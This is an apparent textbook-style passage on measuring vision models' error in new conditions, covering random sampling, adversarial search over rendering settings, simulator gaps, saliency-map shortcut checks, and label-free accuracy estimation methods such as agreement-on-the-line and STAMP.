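Collecting more images from a site helps more when conditions there vary. A camera fixed to a tree records the same background for months, and a laboratory stains all its slides in much the same way. A car passes thousands of places in a day, so another week of recordings from the same city adds new scenes. This may partly explain why training on photographs from New York prepared a network for California much better than training on slides from three hospitals prepared one for a fourth.

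Where sites are uniform, collecting more data at the same ones soon brings little or no further improvement. Beery and colleagues' network gained 2.4 points at new sites when they first doubled its training pictures, but only 0.4 when they doubled them again. Fergus found no gain beyond about 150 pictures per species, and Lin and colleagues' robots stopped improving after a modest number of demonstrations in each room.

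Adding new sites does not always reduce error, however. Going from two camera sites to ten made little difference, and Compton and colleagues found that adding a second hospital's X-rays often raised the error for the worst-served patients. With only a few sites, a network can still distinguish them and use each one's peculiarities to make predictions. Lin and colleagues saw steady gains across dozens of settings, and in the *WILDS* comparisons the new images came from the sites where the network would be tested. A developer who can add only one or two sites should therefore choose ones that resemble the place where the network will be used.

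Many systems stay in one place. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) argues that the usual focus on new locations differs from what ecologists need in practice. A reserve that keeps its cameras in place for years needs accuracy at those cameras, so pictures from the same sites are the right ones to add. It has to keep collecting them, because conditions at a fixed site change. Beery and colleagues found that training on pictures taken before a certain date and testing on later ones made the task harder, because the vegetation and the animals changed with the seasons. They therefore alternated training days and test days in their test at familiar sites.

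## How to establish error in new conditions without a representative collection

A reserve with fixed cameras can measure a system's error better than most users can, because it can test the system on randomly chosen pictures from those cameras. It doesn't need to build a collection that represents the visual world.

### Random samples from the place of use

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. If its users label 1,000 random images from the place of use, the usual formula gives their estimate of its accuracy a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. The estimate from the billion badly selected images in the earlier example was off by 8.9 points.

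The sample has to be spread over the whole period of use, because a video camera takes 1,000 images in about 33 seconds, and those may show only one scene.

Goldman and Tsotsos give the example of a hospital that tests a model on every X-ray it takes in a year. What the test establishes depends on how widely people apply the result.

| Where people apply the measured error | Assumption this adds |
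|---|---|
| The hospital's X-rays from that year | The labels are correct |
| The same hospital next year | Its patients, scanners and procedures change little |
| A neighbouring hospital | Its X-rays have the same mix |
| Every hospital in the country | All of their X-rays have the same mix |

Goldman and Tsotsos warn that a single false assumption invalidates the claim, and the studies of chest X-rays suggest that the third assumption is often false. Developers could avoid relying on the last two assumptions by picking hospitals at random, but the number of hospitals would then limit the precision. If hospitals' error rates typically differ from the national average by five percentage points, the average over three random hospitals will typically be off by about 2.9 points, however many X-rays each hospital supplies. With 30 hospitals, the typical difference falls to about 0.9 points.

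A sample of this size also reveals little about rare failures. A thousand images without a mistake rule out only error rates above about 0.3%, and a condition that occurs once in 10,000 images has a 90% chance of not appearing in the sample. An average error rate can also hide more common problems. Goldman and Tsotsos imagine a model that makes no mistakes on 99% of the population and fails on everyone else. Its 1% error rate would meet a 5% limit. A random sample of 1,000 people would include about ten from the smaller group, enough to expose the problem if someone checks the groups separately.

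A sample of today's images also cannot cover a scanner that the hospital buys next year. With robots, the system itself can change the images. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) points out that a robot's actions affect what its camera records next, so pictures taken while a person was steering may not match those taken when the robot steers itself.

### Searching for the worst case

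Yuille and Liu suggest creating dangerous scenes deliberately, because random samples contain so few of them. Their example is stereo vision, in which a program judges distance by comparing the views from two cameras. Shiny or textureless surfaces are known to cause mistakes, so researchers have used computer graphics to vary these hazards and test which programs still judge distance accurately.

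This works when the hazards are few and already known. Yuille and Liu accept that in most visual tasks the hazards are many and not already known, and propose searching more broadly by hiding parts of objects or changing their materials, as long as people could still recognise the objects. Goldman and Tsotsos similarly argue that engineers can stress a metal part until it breaks because they understand how it breaks, but testing a network on well-lit animals would not reveal that it fails in the dark.

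An automatic search can find some hazards that nobody has listed. Shu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner*, a study that Yuille co-wrote, tested networks on computer-drawn objects from 55 classes. A search program controlled nine settings, including the viewpoint and the lighting. After each picture it checked how much probability the network gave to the right class, then chose new settings to push that number down. The score for a set of objects is roughly

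average over objects of (lowest probability found for the right class).

The team tried two search methods, reinforcement learning and Bayesian optimisation. The first makes settings that worked more likely to come up again. The second estimates the results for untried settings and picks the most promising. The table shows the average probability that a ResNet-34 gave to the right class.

| Search method | At the start | After 100 steps | After 300 | After 500 |
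|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 69.0% | 68.6% | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 64.2% | 54.9% | 48.1% | 45.6% |

The nine settings, with 100 values each, allow 10^18 possible pictures of each object. The search found serious weaknesses after trying a tiny fraction of them, so the number of possible pictures is much less of an obstacle to finding failures than to covering every case.

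A search that finds no weaknesses does not prove that there are none, because the search itself may be poor. The two searches gave very different impressions of the same kind of network, and anyone who had stopped the reinforcement-learning search after 100 steps would have seen almost no weakness.

The team also deliberately created a weakness by training a network only on views within 30 degrees of horizontal. As expected, the search found that the network misclassified cans seen from above and below. In another test, the average probability after 200 steps was 63.8% for a network trained on ten pictures of each object and 18.9% for one trained on a single picture of each. More pictures of the same objects seem to improve the worst case, but the network with fewer pictures was also trained less and may have been worse on ordinary views too.

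Some of the failures may be unfair to count. Shu and colleagues note that barrels and bowls look much alike from below, so a person might confuse them too. To turn a worst case into an error rate, developers also need to know how often the bad settings occur in use, which is the kind of information they lacked in the first place.

Protecting a model against one kind of worst case can also make it more vulnerable to others. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, found that versions of CLIP designed to be more robust could be more vulnerable to difficult natural images. Goldman and Tsotsos explain that current methods can mathematically prove that a network's answer will not change under small alterations to an image, but a proof for all the images in use would need a precise description of those images.

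### When the simulator is wrong

Simulated tests introduce their own distribution shift between the simulator and the real world. *ROBOGATE* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a robot-control model succeeded in 97.65% of trials in one simulator but in none of 68 scenarios in another, although the researchers kept the environment, camera, instructions and starting conditions the same.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compares simulation with reality, using a small vehicle on indoor tracks and a virtual copy of both. It reports matching tests run in four ways: entirely in simulation, with a real vehicle that received simulated camera images, with virtual obstacles added to real camera images, and entirely in reality. Some failures did not carry over from one kind of test to another. Differences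 in what the sensors recorded mattered more than differences in how the vehicle moved, and adding virtual obstacles to real images came closest to reality.

That is a particular problem for image classifiers, because their input is the part that simulators get wrong. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, likewise said that a simulator good enough to test a car's steering decisions may be unsuitable for testing its vision.

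Simulators are more trustworthy for comparing conditions than for measuring real-world error. *Fail2Drive* (2026) pairs each altered driving route with an ordinary one at the same place and with the same traffic, so any difference in performance comes from the alteration. It does not claim that the results transfer directly to real roads. Developers can check a simulated failure by photographing a similar scene, but a simulated success is harder to check because nobody knows which detail missing from the simulation would have caused a failure.

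### Inspecting how a model decides

Goldman and Tsotsos would rather judge a model by what it bases its decisions on. A model that recognises a banana by its yellow colour and curved shape deserves some trust, but one that recognises ships by the water around them does not. They say nobody should use a model in a safety-critical setting until people can understand why it makes its decisions.

Ordinary tests often fail to reveal that a model relies on misleading cues because, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out, test images often share those cues with the training images. The question is whether the available tools are better at detecting this reliance.

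The most common tools produce a heat map of the parts of an image that most affected the answer. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a test of two of them on a network trained on pictures of cars and cats, with a small white square in the top-left corner of every car picture. The network learned to use the square. On new pictures with the square, Grad-CAM highlighted that corner every time, and a simpler saliency map did so 96% of the time. On pictures without the square, Grad-CAM still highlighted the corner 92% of the time, but the saliency map did so only 56% of the time.

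Grad-CAM did worse in a similar test. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers put a coloured patch on training pictures of sheep, and the network then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM did not reveal why, because the pictures the network got wrong had no patch. The researchers found the cause by tracing a mistake back to the training pictures that had influenced it most.

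In both cases, the researchers knew what they were looking for. Real shortcuts can be harder to spot because they may move around the picture or appear only occasionally, as *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes. Most checks also involve inspecting heat maps one at a time. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) instead proposes statistical tests across a whole dataset, which should at least reduce the risk of reading a pattern into a few chosen examples.

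Explanation tools such as heat maps can raise suspicions that a network relies on a shortcut, but they are too unreliable to replace testing. To know how often a heat map misses a shortcut, researchers would need a representative collection of shortcuts, which is no easier to build than a representative collection of images. Even a correct explanation does not give an error rate, because a network may rely on the animal rather than the background and still confuse a horse with a donkey.

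### Estimating error from unlabelled images

Unlabelled pictures from a new site are usually easy to collect, and researchers have proposed several methods for estimating a model's error from them alone. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that no such method can work for every kind of shift between the training data and the new data.

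A small example shows why. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia whenever the lungs look cloudy. At its home hospital, 150 of 300 X-rays look cloudy, and 90 of those patients have pneumonia, as do 10 of the 150 with clear X-rays. The model therefore makes 70 mistakes, an error of 23%. At a new hospital, 210 of 300 X-rays look cloudy. There are at least two possible reasons:

- Cloudy lungs are more common, but a cloudy X-ray means the same as before. Then 84 of the cloudy X-rays and 6 of the clear ones mislead the model, and its error is 30%.
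- Pneumonia is more common, but sick and healthy patients look the same as before. Then 200 patients are sick, 20 of them with clear X-rays, and 30 healthy patients have cloudy ones. The error is 17%.

The unlabelled X-rays could be identical in the two cases. More of them would not help, but a few dozen diagnoses might.

Every method must therefore assume something about the shift. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), the usual assumption is that the relation between images and labels stays the same, as in the first case. The error bound by Ben-David and colleagues has the same weakness, because developers generally cannot estimate its λ term without labels from the new population (*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, 2026).

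Garg and colleagues estimate error from the model's confidence. If the model errs on 10% of familiar images, they find the confidence level that 10% of those images fall below. If 25% of the new images fall below the same level, they predict a 25% error on them. The method fails when the model has high confidence in wrong answers.

Baek and colleagues use several networks instead. Two networks agree on an image if they give the same answer, whether or not it is right, so measuring agreement takes no labels. The team found that when accuracy on new images follows a straight line, as in the experiments by Miller and colleagues, agreement follows nearly the same line:

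z(agreement on new images) = a × z(agreement on familiar images) + b.

Developers can find a and b from unlabelled images, then put a network's accuracy on familiar images into the same formula to predict its accuracy on new ones. For ImageNet-V2, a is 0.972 and b is −0.274, so the formula predicts 70.7% accuracy for a network that scores 80% on the standard ImageNet test. The line fitted to measured accuracies gives 68.7%.

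| Shift | Variation in agreement that the line explains | Average miss, agreement method | Average miss, confidence method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, later years | 99.5% | 1.3 points | 1.5 points |
| ImageNet-V2 | 99.3% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10.2, a remake of CIFAR-10 | 99.6% | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Wildlife cameras, new sites | 42.4% | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Tissue slides, new hospital | 22.6% | 5.5 | 11.9 |

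The agreement method gives a useful warning. In the last two rows, developers can see without labels that the agreement rates are scattered far from any line. But Baek and colleagues only observed the link between agreement and accuracy, and it is not guaranteed to hold. If all the networks had learned to call any animal on grass a horse, they would agree on the wrong label for every donkey there.

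The networks must also differ enough from one another, which is a problem when developers fine-tune them all from one large model. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that CLIP versions differing only in the order of their training images agreed too often on new images, so their predicted accuracy would be too high. Starting each version with a different random final layer reduced the average relative error of the predictions from 37% to 15% on distorted CIFAR-10 images.

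### Ranking models with no images from the new site

Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, go further and use no images from the new site at all. Their method compares a model's outputs for two X-rays of the same patient with its outputs for X-rays of two different patients:

STAMP = 1 − (average squared difference, same patient) / (average squared difference, different patients).

If these averages are 0.2 and 1, the score is 0.8. A high score means a model's output depends more on the patient than on incidental differences between X-rays. For ordinary photographs, the method compares pairs from the same class with pairs from different classes.

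Mahbub and Biswas scored 44 models on X-rays from the NIH collection and compared the resulting ranking with the models' AUC on four outside collections. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly, was between 0.84 and 0.86 on three of them and 0.31 on the fourth, which covers only pneumonia. The average was 0.715, compared with 0.727 when the models were ranked by their AUC on NIH's own labelled X-rays, so on X-rays the new score was no better than the test that developers already run. The score was more useful on photographs, where it predicted accuracy on ObjectNet well even among models with similar ImageNet accuracy.

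The confidence and agreement methods averaged only 0.38 and 0.32 on the X-rays, even though they used images from the outside hospitals. They were designed to estimate accuracy, not to rank models by AUC, but the result is still a reason not to rely on them in medicine without checking them first.

The theory behind STAMP assumes that the relation between images and labels stays the same, that the shift is limited, and that a model's output does not change too sharply when an image changes slightly. It also assumes that error rises as outputs within a class spread out and falls as the classes move apart. Even if these assumptions hold, the theory gives no useful error rate, because its approximate ceiling on error includes the term 4 × (1 − STAMP) / STAMP, which is 97% for the highest score among the 44 models, 0.805. All the pairs come from one source, so they don't test a model on any kind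 of scanner that the source never used.

### Collecting images where the system fails

Once a system is in use, its mistakes show which images to collect next. These mistakes are often concentrated in a few kinds of image. For a test on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) lists five groups that contained 8% of the images and, calculated from the reported error rates, three quarters of the mistakes. The error rate was 92% in the worst group and 1.5% outside the five groups.

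That worst group was only 2% of the collection. If developers gathered more images of this kind and reduced the group's error to 1.5%, the overall error would fall from 5.6% to 3.8%. A few hundred more, kept out of training, would be enough to confirm such a large improvement within the group.

They would not show how error had changed in other conditions. Adding images can raise error there, as it did for some patients when Compton and colleagues added a second hospital's X-rays. To check the overall rate, developers need a large random sample of images from the place of use. With 1,000 images before the change and another 1,000 after it, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.9 points, slightly more than the improvement. With 4,000 each time, it would be about 0.9 points.

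Targeted collection works best when many mistakes share a cause, which those on ImageNet-A do not. It also depends on someone noticing the mistakes. It is easy to notice when a wildlife camera reports an animal in an empty picture, but a missed tumour may go unnoticed for years. Software that flags unfamiliar images can help, but Goldman and Tsotsos point out that its developers have the same difficulty showing how often it fails, and that a car on a motorway cannot stop using its vision system whenever a scene looks strange. Developers who collect images only after complaints will mostly learn about obvious mistakes. To find the others, they have to label some of the images that nobody complained about.
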